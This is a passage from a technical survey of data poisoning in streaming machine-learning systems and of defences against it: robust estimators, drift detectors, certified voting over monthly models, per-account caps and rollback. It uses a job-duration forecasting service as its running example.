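The slab filter succeeded under two conditions. First, the attacker could not alter the clean data used to set the filter. In a drifting stream, that data goes out of date and the operator has to replace it from the stream itself. Second, the attacker's target was the exact reverse of the clean model, which requires pushing backwards along the line that the filter protects. An attacker who wants wrong predictions for one small customer may not need to push in that direction.

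### Attacks built to pass the filters

Well-prepared attackers had already defeated data filters when the whole training set was available at once. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks designed to get past common anomaly detectors, which remove records that lie far from their neighbours, that the model fits badly, or that do not follow the main patterns in the data. By adding 3% poisoned records, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

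Many older attacks, whose designers had not considered defences, failed against the same detectors. A filter therefore does stop a careless attacker.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that these filters are weak because they assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones. An attacker can place poisoned records close to one another, so that each has near neighbours, or use an optimisation program to find harmful records that look normal. The paper lists several newer defences that change the training method instead of removing records. Some of these limit each record's influence, so they do not need to detect poisoned records.

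Later tests have had mixed results. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tried one of Koh and colleagues' attacks on their online learners, and it was ineffective because its design ignores the order in which records arrive. In the BackTime experiments on traffic and weather forecasts, two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing. Whether a filter works depends on the combination of attack, filter and learning method, so success against one attack is weak evidence that the filter will stop another.

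### When a bad batch looks like drift

All of these checks compare new data with old, so they can flag real drift as well as errors. If every duration for one customer doubles overnight, the customer may have moved to larger files, or a logging bug may be counting each job twice. If the logged values are identical in both cases, no calculation on them can distinguish the two causes. The operator needs outside evidence, such as timings from a second clock or the fact that the change began with a software release.

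Drift is hard to identify even without bad records. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey that also tests many detectors, uses both real and artificial streams because real drift can be noisy and hard to identify.

Drift detectors usually monitor a classifier's errors. When errors start to rise, the detector gives a warning and the system begins to store recent records. If errors keep rising, the system trains a new classifier on the stored records and replaces the old one. An attacker who imitates drift can therefore get the system to install a classifier trained largely on records the attacker chose. During real drift, an attacker can delay the adaptation by sending records that contradict the change.

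### A drift detector for poisoned streams

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, built a detector meant to follow real drift and ignore false drift. They assume that real drift comes to dominate the stream, while poisoned records appear occasionally and remain a small share. This assumption is reasonable for a large stream, but not for a customer who has only ten jobs when five of them are bad.

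The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the records it receives. Its reconstruction error is higher for unfamiliar records. The detector computes the average error for each batch of 25 to 100 records, tracks its trend, and signals drift if the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the new one. Two additions protect it from poisoned records. One reduces the influence of extreme records when the network updates, and the other models noise explicitly and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

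Korycki and Krawczyk compared it with five established detectors on 12 streams of between one million and 9.6 million records. One attack changed the labels of 5% to 25% of records at random. The other inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, each a block of 250 artificial records with its own consistent pattern.

The paper defines its main measure as the share of accuracy lost under attack, but treats the highest values as the best. Its description of the accuracy curves makes sense only if the tables show the share retained, so the scores below are interpreted that way. Across the 12 streams, the new detector averaged 0.82 under random label changes and 0.75 under false concepts, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best of the five rivals. The new detector scored highest on every stream, and still did when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels.

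Korycki and Krawczyk also removed the two protective additions in turn. The averages in this table include the runs with few labels.

| Version of the detector | Random label changes | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Reduced influence of extreme records | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Without either addition, the detector was not much better than its rivals, so its robustness came from the additions rather than the neural network. Limiting extreme records helped more against scattered false labels, and the noise model more against coherent blocks.

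Under the heaviest false-concept attack, all five rival methods left the classifier worse than random guessing. Korycki and Krawczyk attribute this to the attacker's records taking over the updates. The result is still hard to explain, because the attack's 100 blocks of 250 records made up about 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest. A classifier that returned to clean data after each block should have had plenty of time to recover.

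The "adversarial" attacks were also fairly simple. Some changed labels at random, which resembles careless data entry, and others used false concepts that a standard program generated without adapting them to the detector. An attacker who knew about the noise model could try to send records that it treats as normal, as Koh and colleagues did with older filters.

*Online AutoML* (2026) ran one of the five established detectors, which measures the gap between successive errors, on poisoned network traffic from internet-connected devices. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning, and the paper warns against taking an alarm as proof of an attack. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* concludes that attacks designed for a classifier work differently against the drift detector that runs alongside it.

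### Accidents at full scale and attacks in the laboratory

The Instagram study involved real faults, tens of thousands of features, and engineers who had to act on the alerts, but it did not include an attacker. The filter experiments included a determined attacker, but the realistic version used streams of at most 1,000 records. Korycki and Krawczyk used long streams and an attacker who did not adapt. Combining the best results from each study would be risky because the two kinds of check work on different quantities.

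A system like GATE looks for changes large enough to harm a whole model. Five bad durations among a day's 100,000 jobs will not make any batch statistic stand out, even if they ruin the estimates for a customer with ten jobs. The operator could check each group separately, but that would multiply the false alarms. With the 560 rare kinds of training job at Meta and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, engineers would get five or six false alarms every night, each based on about ten records.

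Filters on single records could catch some of those five jobs, but they pose a different risk to small groups. The best settings in the laboratory discarded 10% to 30% of clean records because they were unusual. A filter that discards the most unusual fifth of the data could remove many records of rare kinds of job, leaving the model with even fewer examples of the jobs for which a bad record already does the most harm.

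## Robust estimators for streams in theory and simulation

Filters have to decide which records are bad, and the model loses good data when they wrongly reject a record. A robust estimator is an estimation rule that does not require this decision, because a limited share of records can change its result by only a bounded amount, whatever values those records contain.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad records that can push its result arbitrarily far. A single bad record can do this to a plain mean, because it shifts the mean by its weight times its error, and the error has no limit.

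The median is the middle value of the sorted records. Suppose a customer's last five jobs took 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 minutes, so the median is 40. If the log shows 600 for the two shortest, the sorted values are 40, 42, 44, 600 and 600, and the median is 44. Two bad records cannot move the median of five outside the range of the three good ones. With three bad records, the median can itself be a bad value, and if all three are logged as 600, the forecast becomes 600.

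A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. The table compares it with the other two. The last column assumes that the correct durations follow a bell curve centered on 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and that a tenth of all records wrongly show 600.

| Estimator | Bad records that break it, of 5 | Of 25 | Breakdown point, long log | Estimate with 10% bad records |
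|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0% | 96.0 minutes |
| Trimmed mean, 20% off each end | 2 | 6 | 20% | 41.6 minutes |
| Median | 3 | 13 | 50% | 41.4 minutes |

Bad records still affect the median when their share is below the breakdown point. Here the bad durations all lie above the good ones, which moves the median up to about the 56th percentile of the good durations, and a longer log does not remove this bias.

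The median also has drawbacks when every record is good. On bell-shaped data, the median of 100 records is about as noisy as the mean of 64. If a few real jobs run for days, the median lies well below the mean, so an operator who multiplies the median by the number of jobs will reserve too little machine time.

### The share that counts is the share in the window

If each record independently has a 10% chance of being bad, three or more of the last five records are bad in about 0.9% of windows. In a window of 25, the median fails only if 13 or more records are bad, which happens in about one in six million windows.

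Those figures depend heavily on records being corrupted independently. A logging bug that damages every record for three and a half days affects only about 1% of a year's data, but it affects 12% of a 30-day window and can fill a one-day window completely. No median can help in the last case, because the window contains no good records.

Recency weighting lowers the number of bad records needed to determine a weighted median. The weighted median is the value at which half the total weight has accumulated after sorting the records. With exponential weights and $\alpha = 0.3$, the two newest records hold 51% of the weight, so two bad records in a row determine the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes seven in a row.

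### Huber's loss and the median of means

For models with many parameters, engineers usually change the loss. The statistician Peter Huber proposed one that treats small errors like the squared loss and large ones like the absolute loss. For a prediction error $e$ and a threshold $\delta$,

$$\ell_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2, & |e| \le \delta, \\ \delta|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2, & |e| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

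The loss keeps growing with the error, but its slope never exceeds $\delta$. Since a gradient step is proportional to the slope, this limits how far one record can move the model. If the job service's estimate is a single number, 40 minutes, with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\delta = 20$, a record of 600 minutes moves the estimate by 2 minutes instead of 56. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this loss because it resists large errors better than the squared loss and is easier to optimise than the absolute loss.

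Huber's loss gives no such protection against records with unusual inputs. In the earlier regression on file sizes, a 100-minute error in the record of the 30-gigabyte job raised the prediction for such jobs by 91 minutes. If the other nine jobs lay exactly on a line, the fitted regression would miss every record by less than 16 minutes. Huber's loss with $\delta = 20$ is the same as squared loss for misses under 20 minutes, so it would give the same fit, and the prediction would still be 91 minutes too high.

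The median of means is another compromise between the mean and the median. The operator splits the records into $K$ blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages:

$$\hat{\mu} = \operatorname{median}(\bar{y}_1, \dots, \bar{y}_K).$$

With large blocks, the median of block means estimates the mean even for skewed durations, but a single bad record can ruin its whole block. If an operator splits 25 records into five blocks of five, and each record has a 10% chance of being bad, then each block has a 41% chance of containing a bad record. There is a 33% chance that three or more blocks do, which is enough to corrupt the estimate. The plain median of the same 25 records almost never fails.

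The method works best when bad records are much rarer, or when good records occasionally take extreme values. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, use it to make a moderately reliable test very reliable, by running the test on each block and taking the median result. The number of blocks they need is $K = 8\ln(1/\omega)$, rounded up, where $\omega$ is the chance of failure, so 56 blocks reduce that chance to one in a thousand.

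### Robust exponential smoothing

Lowering $\alpha$ makes an exponentially weighted average less sensitive to outliers, but it also makes the average lag behind the series. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) illustrates this with $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05.

Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust forecasting with exponential and Holt–Winters smoothing*, keep $\alpha$ and clean each record before it enters the average. Let $\hat{y}_t$ be the forecast for record $y_t$, and $\hat\sigma_t$ a running estimate of the typical size of forecast errors. Each record goes through four steps:

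1. Calculate the error $r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$.
2. Update the typical size with a smoothing factor $\phi$: $\hat\sigma_t^2 = \phi\,\rho(r_t/\hat\sigma_{t-1})\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2 + (1-\phi)\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$.
3. If $r_t$ is larger than $2\hat\sigma_t$ in either direction, cut it back to that limit. The cleaned record $y_t^*$ is the forecast plus the error that remains.
4. Update the forecast as usual: $\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t^* + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_t$.

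The function $\rho$ in step 2 stops one huge error from inflating the typical size. *Robust Factorization of Real-world Tensor Streams with Patterns, Missing Values, and Outliers* (2021) gives the usual settings, under which $\rho(x)$ equals $2.52\,(1-(1-(x/2)^2)^3)$ for $x$ between −2 and 2, and 2.52 outside that range.

Suppose the job service forecasts 40 minutes with a typical error of 5, and uses $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\phi = 0.1$. The next logged value is 600 minutes. The typical error rises to 5.4, the cleaned record is 50.7, and the next forecast is 43.2, compared with 208 under ordinary smoothing.

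The cap grows when large errors keep coming, by about 7% per record in this example. This lets the forecast follow a lasting change, but it also lets an attacker raise the forecast from 40 to 190 minutes by sending 21 consecutive reports of 600 minutes.

Cleaning has to come before the update. *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells* (2017) points out that in classical smoothing each forecast error feeds into all later ones, so ignoring a bad record when fitting the model does not remove its effect. Gelper and colleagues' method also chooses $\alpha$ robustly, because a few outliers in the history can otherwise distort the choice.

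In their simulations the method forecast well on series with and without outliers, on series with frequent extreme values, and when the assumed model was wrong. An earlier robust smoothing method (Cipra, 1992) had an unstable updating formula. *Computational Aspects of Robust Holt-Winters Smoothing Based on M-Estimation* (Croux, Gelper and Fried, 2008) replaced that formula and obtained smaller forecast errors in simulation.

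### A Kalman filter that discounts surprising records

A Kalman filter treats the true level of a series as a hidden quantity that drifts, and calculates how uncertain its own estimate of that level is. Let $p$ be the variance of the estimate and $r$ the variance of single records around the true level. In the simplest case the update is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \hat{y}_t + \frac{p}{p+r}\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t).$$

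Once $p$ settles at a constant value, this is an exponentially weighted average with $\alpha = p/(p+r)$. In the abstract of *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt-Winters Smoothing*, Croux, Gelper and Fried describe their robust smoothing method as equivalent to a particular robust Kalman filter.

*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) introduces a filter named WoLF, for weighted observation likelihood filter. The likelihood measures how well a possible level explains the new record. WoLF multiplies its logarithm by a weight $W^2$ that depends on the gap between the record and its forecast, as *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) sets out. A weight of 1 gives back the ordinary filter. For bell-shaped noise, the weighting is the same as replacing $r$ with $r/W^2$, so the filter treats a surprising record as a very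 noisy one. One possible weight is

$$W^2 = \frac{1}{1+e^2/c^2},$$

where $e$ is the forecast error and $c$ sets how quickly trust declines.

With $r = 25$, $c = 10$ and a normal $\alpha$ of 0.3, the 600-minute record moves the job forecast by less than 0.1 minutes. An error of about 12 minutes moves it most, by 1.8 minutes, and larger errors move it less. In robust smoothing, by contrast, every error beyond the cap has the same effect.

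The 2024 paper reports that WoLF runs as fast as the ordinary filter and performs better on a wide range of filtering problems, while the robust alternatives were either slower or no more accurate. It also acknowledges that the operator has to know $r$ and the speed of drift in advance, and that the filter is not robust to sudden jumps in the true level.

### The cost of robustness in delay

The main objection to all these methods is that the first records after a real change look like outliers, so a robust rule reacts late. To measure this delay for the job service, suppose a customer's jobs always take exactly 40 minutes, then abruptly switch to always taking 80. The table shows how many new jobs each predictor needs before its forecast is within 10 minutes of the new level, and the sum of its forecast errors until then. The last two columns show the largest forecast error if jobs keep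 taking 40 minutes but the log contains one 600-minute record, or three in a row. The robust methods use the settings above.

| Predictor | Jobs to get within 10 minutes | Total error while catching up | Largest error, one bad record | Largest error, three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, α = 0.3 | 4 | 133 | 168 | 368 |
| Robust smoothing | 8 | 243 | 3 | 10 |
| WoLF | 13 | 388 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
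| Mean of last 5 | 4 | 120 | 112 | 336 |
| Median of last 5 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 560 |
| Mean of last 25 | 19 | 520 | 22 | 67 |
| Median of last 25 | 13 | 520 | 0 | 0 |

The objection clearly applies to robust smoothing, which takes twice as long as the ordinary weighted average, and to WoLF, which takes about three times as long. It applies differently to the median. After a sudden change, a median and a mean over the same window have the same total error, but the median stays at the old level for a while and then jumps to the new one, while the mean moves gradually. The median's delay comes from the longer window an operator needs to make it unlikely that most records in the window are bad.

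Because of its extra delay, robust smoothing adds about 110 minutes of total forecast error compared with the ordinary weighted average each time the durations double, but it avoids about 550 minutes for each isolated 600-minute record. In this example, it therefore has lower total error unless genuine doublings are more than five times as common as such records. Its advantage would be smaller if the errors in the log were smaller.

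Some evidence from real data suggests that delay varies between robust methods. *RobustTrend* (2019) compares several trend filters on a Yahoo data stream that contains both an outlier and a sudden rise. An existing robust filter and a popular non-robust one both followed the rise late, and the outlier also disturbed the non-robust one. The paper's own method, based on Huber's loss, followed the rise promptly and ignored the outlier. This evidence comes from a single series, which was chosen to illustrate the paper's method.

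### How quickly any detector can react

Some of the delay is unavoidable. Tang and colleagues studied detectors that raise an alarm when the average of the good records changes, in streams where up to a share $\varepsilon$ of records may take any value. They proved limits that hold for every detector that controls its rate of false alarms.

Bad records can be arranged to hide a small enough change, so the operator cannot detect it however long they wait. If the operator knows only that the standard deviation of good records is at most $s$, any change up to $s\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ can be hidden, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of bad records. For job durations with a standard deviation of 60 minutes and 10% bad records, that is about 13 minutes.

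For moderate changes, the delay falls with the square of the size of the change, as it does without contamination. For large changes, it falls more slowly and then stops falling, because a run of bad records can look like a real change. If 10% of records are bad, the chance that $k$ records in a row are all bad is $0.1^k$. An operator who accepts a one in 10,000 risk of mistaking such a run for a real change has to see four new records, whether durations have doubled or grown a thousandfold.

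Tang and colleagues propose a detector that compares the earliest records with the latest, using medians for short blocks and a robust mean for long ones. They tested it on streams of 2,400 artificial records, 10% of which were bad, with the average changing after the 600th record. They did 2,000 runs for each size of change. As predicted, the detection delay stopped falling once the change was large enough.

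The bad records in this test were random values centred on the old average, so they were much less harmful than the theorem allows. Changes of up to 1% or 3% of a standard deviation, depending on the distribution, did not raise the alarm rate, whereas the worst case would hide changes of up to 22%. The detector also needs the contamination fraction as an input, which an operator rarely knows. By the theorem's formula, the detector could use the robust mean at the 600th record only on blocks of about 400 or more records, so the robust mean cannot help a customer with ten jobs.

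### Why medians lose accuracy in many dimensions

When each record contains many numbers, an operator could take the median of each one separately. Suppose each number has a standard deviation of 1 and 10% of records are bad, with all their numbers too high. Each median moves by about 0.14. The error in the estimated centre is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, or $0.14\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ numbers, which is 1.4 for 100 numbers and 14 for 10,000. The breakdown point is still 50%, but the error can be large even when far fewer records are bad.

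Better methods use the fact that bad records cannot move a mean far without increasing the variance. If 1% of records lie 100 standard deviations away in one direction, they move the mean by 1 and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. If the variance in every direction is below 2, that 1% can lie at most about 10 standard deviations away, which moves the mean by 0.1.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, build on an established filter that works as follows:

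1. Calculate the mean of the records and their variance in every direction.
2. If no direction has an unusually large variance, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove or give less weight to the records that lie furthest out in a direction of large variance, and start again.

The proof shows that step 3 removes more bad records than good ones. The filter can leave bad records in place as long as their combined effect on the mean is small. Unlike the checks in the previous section, it does not have to identify individual bad records correctly.

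Earlier versions had to store the whole dataset. In a stream, the program reads each record only once, so it can't start again with a cleaned dataset. Diakonikolas and colleagues store the filters instead, and each filter needs little more than a direction and a cut-off. The program applies all the existing filters to new records and builds the next filter from the records that pass. The method needs few filters, so memory grows roughly in proportion to $d$, whereas earlier methods with comparable accuracy needed at least $d^2$.

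The guaranteed error does not grow with the dimension. If the variance of the good records is at most 1 in every direction, the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the good records also have few extreme values and a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, the error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. With 1% bad records ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), these bounds are about 0.1 and 0.02, leaving out the constants. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) removes the logarithm for Gaussian data by filtering in several directions at once, but only against an attacker who adds records without altering or deleting good ones.

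The same approach protects principal component analysis, which the attackers in *Antidote* misled by adding variance along one route. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a single-pass method that finds a direction whose true variance is nearly the largest possible. The shortfall is at most on the order of $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 5% when 1% of records are bad, if the constant is 1.

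These theorems are strong, but their conditions fit production streams poorly. The basic method needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon$ records. With $d = 1{,}000$ inputs and a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of bad records, that is 100 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, while LEAP trains on about 750,000. The proofs also assume that all records are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which rules out drift and attackers who change tactics during the stream.

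### Where standard robust methods failed

Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection*, chose a method that is simpler to run. It estimates the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the records, by taking a step of fixed length towards each new record $X$:

$$m_{n+1} = m_n + \gamma_{n+1}\,\frac{X_{n+1}-m_n}{\lVert X_{n+1}-m_n\rVert}.$$

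The step has length $\gamma_{n+1}$ no matter how far away the record is. The program averages these estimates of the centre, estimates the spread of the data in a similar way, and flags records unusually far from the centre relative to that spread.

The geometric median has a breakdown point of 50%, but its error also grows with the dimension. Every record pulls the estimate towards itself with equal force. Good records in $d$ dimensions lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so when the estimate is a distance $D$ from the centre, each good record pulls it back with only about $D/\sqrt{d}$ of that force on average. If all the bad records pull in the same direction, the good and bad pulls balance when $D$ is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of bad records. This is 1.1 for 100 dimensions and 10% bad records.

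Guillot and colleagues compared their method with two established ones, neither of which has a streaming version. MCD (minimum covariance determinant) estimates the centre and spread from the most tightly grouped subset of the records. OGK combines robust estimates for pairs of variables. In simulations with widely scattered bad records, all the robust methods gave stable estimates of the spread, and MCD performed best, while the ordinary estimate became very inaccurate.

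When the bad records instead formed a tight cluster near the centre, MCD and OGK got worse as contamination increased. MCD relies on bad records lying far from the centre, so it discarded good records or kept bad ones. The streaming method still estimated the spread accurately. But no method identified the bad records well, because they lay among the good ones. The streaming method also wrongly flagged more than the intended 5% of good records.

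The team also used server recordings with 38 measurements per minute and labelled anomalies. On two of the three machines shown, MCD and OGK missed many more anomalies than the streaming method, which reached a low miss rate within a few thousand records. Many of the measurements rose and fell together, and MCD became unstable because tiny changes in the chosen subset altered its result.

The server test is closer to production than the simulations, but Guillot and colleagues used the anomaly labels to set the alarm thresholds, which an operator could not do with live data. The step length $\gamma$ also shrinks as records accumulate, which makes the estimate more precise on stable data but slower to follow drift.

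### Partial pooling for small groups

None of these methods does much for a customer with five jobs, three of them bad. The operator can bring in information from other customers through partial pooling, which mixes the customer's own average $\bar{y}$ with the overall average $\mu_0$:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{n\,\bar{y} + m\,\mu_0}{n+m}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of the customer's own records, and $m$ is the number of records the overall average counts as. With $n = 5$ and $m = 20$, the weight of each of the customer's records falls from 20% to 4%, so a duration that is 100 minutes too long moves the forecast by 4 minutes instead of 20. The weight of the overall average falls as the customer runs more jobs, reaching 10% after 180 jobs.

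The drawback is a bias towards the overall average. If this customer's jobs take 100 minutes and the overall average is 40, the forecast is 52 minutes even when every record is correct.

Statistical theory suggests setting $m$ to the variance of one customer's jobs divided by the variance between customers' true averages. If job durations have a standard deviation of 60 minutes within each customer, $m = 20$ is right when the true averages have a standard deviation of about 13 minutes. For a typical customer with five correct records, pooling then reduces the error in estimating the customer's true average from 27 minutes to 12. It makes forecasts more accurate for every customer whose true average is within about 33 minutes of the overall average, and less accurate for the rest. An operator who pools customers that differ more than this gets protection from bad records but systematically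 wrong forecasts for unusual customers.

Pooling reduces a record's weight but does not limit its effect, so the breakdown point is still a single record. A duration logged 10,000 minutes too long would move the pooled forecast by 400 minutes. Replacing $\bar{y}$ with the median of the five jobs prevents this unless at least three of them are bad. Even then, because of pooling, the forecast moves by only a fifth of the error in the median.

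## Limits by time and source, and recovery afterwards

A median or a trimmed mean works only while enough of the records are good, and an attacker who can send unlimited records can outnumber the good ones. Wang and Feizi therefore measure an attack by time instead of by the number of records. Its earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is how long it lasted. With time counted in whole periods, such as months,

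$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1,$$

where $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the first and last records that the attacker inserts or removes. If someone sends bad records in March and April, and the training data end in June, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two. Sending a million records instead of ten changes neither number.

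### One vote per month

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, uses these limits as follows:

1. At the end of each month, the operator trains a new model on that month's records and keeps it unchanged from then on.
2. When a prediction is due, each of the latest $k$ models votes for a label.
3. The label with the most votes wins, and a fixed rule settles ties.

An attack that began $\tau$ months ago cannot have affected the models trained before it, so it can alter at most the last $\tau$ votes. Suppose the job service uses 24 models to predict whether a job will be short or long, and an attack began three months ago. If the 21 older votes split 13 to 8 in favour of "short", then "short" still wins by 13 to 11 even if all three newer votes are for "long". If they split 12 to 9, the attacker can force a tie, and if they split 11 to 10, the attacker can make "long" win.

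A prediction is therefore safe if the winning label leads every other label by more than $\tau$ among the older votes. This is an example of certified robustness, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

A three-month attack may already have ended, so it could have altered any three consecutive models. To certify a prediction, the operator leaves out each run of three models in turn and checks that the lead among the rest is always more than three. The operator can run these checks on live predictions even if some of the data are already bad, to find how early or how long a past attack must have been to change the prediction.

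Each model can also learn from several months of data, but this weakens the protection against long attacks. If each model uses $n$ months of data, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ models. With a year of data per model, a three-month attack can affect 14 of the 24 votes, a majority.

### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tried 20 combinations of training period and number of votes on the 191,939 HuffPost headlines, and scored them on the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months. They counted a prediction as robust only if it was correct and no attack within the limit could change it. With one month per model and 24 votes, a sizeable share of predictions was provably robust to attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The limits on duration are shorter because an attack limited only by duration can fall anywhere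 in the two years those models cover.

The baseline for accuracy is a single model trained on the latest month, which labelled 54.09% of headlines correctly. Wang and Feizi describe the loss from voting as minimal, but they show it only in a graph and don't give a number. The loss is probably larger than average in some categories. For WORLD NEWS, training on a year of headlines instead of a month more than halved accuracy, so most of the 24 models would be badly out of date.

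The extra computation is small, since the operator still trains only one model per month. Each prediction needs 24 votes, but the models can share most of their calculations.

Delay is a more serious drawback. Suppose a customer's short jobs permanently become long, and nothing in their inputs indicates the change. The vote will not switch to "long" until 13 of the 24 models have been trained on the new jobs, which takes 13 months. With daily models it takes 13 days, but an attack of a few weeks can also take over the vote. The method cannot distinguish a lasting change from an attack that lasts equally long.

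Predictions for small groups also become less accurate. A customer with ten logged jobs appears in the training data of at most ten monthly models, so at least 14 votes come from models trained without that customer's data.

### If attackers can change the dates

The proof relies on Wang and Feizi's assumption that the attacker cannot forge timestamps. An attacker who could backdate records could insert bad ones into all 24 months in an afternoon. If the operator keeps old models frozen, a record that arrives today can affect only the newest model, whatever its date. But if the operator rebuilds all 24 models from the log, for example after correcting a bug, the backdated records can affect every model's vote and the guarantee no longer holds. Timestamping each record on arrival prevents this unless someone breaks into the log.

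Other security software makes similar assumptions. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems that detect intrusions from a computer's own activity records, lists one system that assumes nobody has tampered with the logs and another that assumes the audit data are trustworthy. A third trusts the operating system's logs and stores them on a separate secure server.

### A certificate for an attacker who watches the model

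In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of guarantee, for models that update after every record. They assume that each arriving record is poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker can study the model's whole history before choosing the record's contents, but must choose them from a permitted set, such as inputs below a certain size.

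Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage when the model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. The proof needs a function $\lambda$ and a number $c$ such that, for every possible $\theta$ and every permitted record,

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \le c .$$

When we add up this inequality over many updates, all the $\lambda$ terms cancel except the first and last. Their contribution to the average shrinks towards zero, so the long-run average damage is at most $c$, whatever the attacker's strategy. Finding a $\lambda$ that makes $c$ small is difficult, but Bose and colleagues give practical ways to do this for running means and linear classifiers.

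They tested classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of records poisoned. The damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certificate. They also used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Poor choices of these settings left a model vulnerable.

Bose and colleagues object that Wang and Feizi's attacker alters a stored dataset all at once and doesn't react to the model. The objection matters less for the voting proof, which covers every set of records an attacker could insert during the attack, including one chosen by watching the model. The objection would matter if the damaged model's predictions changed what honest customers did next.

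The certificate from Bose and colleagues bounds average damage, so it doesn't protect any particular prediction. It assumes that honest data do not drift. It also assumes, as the $\nu/(1-\nu)$ limit for centroids does, that the attacker supplies only a fixed share of the records. The team leaves neural networks to future work.

### Caps on each account

An operator can also limit how much any one source contributes. Suppose the job service calculates an average duration for all customers and reduces the weight of records from busy accounts so that no account has more than 1% of the total weight. If a data check accepts only durations between 0 and 600 minutes, one account can move the average by at most 6 minutes, and five accounts by at most 30. If the service uses a weighted median instead, an attacker needs about 50 accounts to control the result.

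A cap cannot be lower than an equal share of the weight, which is 5% with 20 customers. A strict cap also reduces the influence of honest large customers, which can make the model less accurate for the jobs they run most.

The voting method can also divide the data by account instead of by month. The operator divides the accounts into groups and trains one model per group, so one account can change only one vote. If 25 models vote 18 to 7, an attacker needs accounts in at least six groups to change the result.

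These guarantees are based on the number of accounts, and one attacker can open many. If all accounts have equal weight and 1,000 are honest, 250 fake accounts supply 20% of the data, and 1,000 supply half. Fake accounts can also reach every voting group. In federated learning, many devices train a model together. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that existing defences often have limited effect when many of the devices are malicious.

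A per-account cap therefore protects the model only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. The operator could apply the cap to verified companies instead, or limit all accounts opened in the last six months to a combined 5%. With the second limit, an attacker would have to open accounts six months ahead to get more influence, but honest new customers would also have little influence on the model for their first six months.

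A per-account cap fails in two common cases. It does not protect a forecast based only on one customer's history, because every record comes from the same account. It also does not limit the effect of a bug in one version of an app, which can affect thousands of accounts that each stay under the cap. For that, the operator would need a separate cap for each version.

### Rolling back and retraining

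If bad records get through anyway, the quickest repair is to restore an earlier model. Shankar and colleagues describe how on-call engineers at Meta investigate whether a model in use is broken and should go back to an earlier version. In a system like LEAP, which directs its users to the current model through a pointer, the operator can restore the earlier model by moving the pointer back. The operator must also restore any stored summaries that the model reads as inputs, such as LEAP's running means for each job family.

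The earlier model has to predate the damage. If the service keeps 30 nightly versions and a slow attack began 60 days ago, none of them is clean. An older model also lacks recent data. At the rate the frozen click model lost its advantage, going back ten days would lose about half a percentage point.

Rolling back a model doesn't remove the bad records from the log, so the next retraining will use them again unless the operator deletes them. A plain mean is easy to correct. If ten jobs average 96 minutes and one of them is wrongly recorded as 600, the other nine average $(960-600)/9 = 40$ minutes. With temporal aggregation, if each model is trained on one month of data, the operator can drop the votes of the models trained on the affected months. For most other models, the reliable method is to delete the bad records and retrain from scratch. This is routine for a system that retrains every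 night, but can be slow and expensive elsewhere, as Unity's recovery was.

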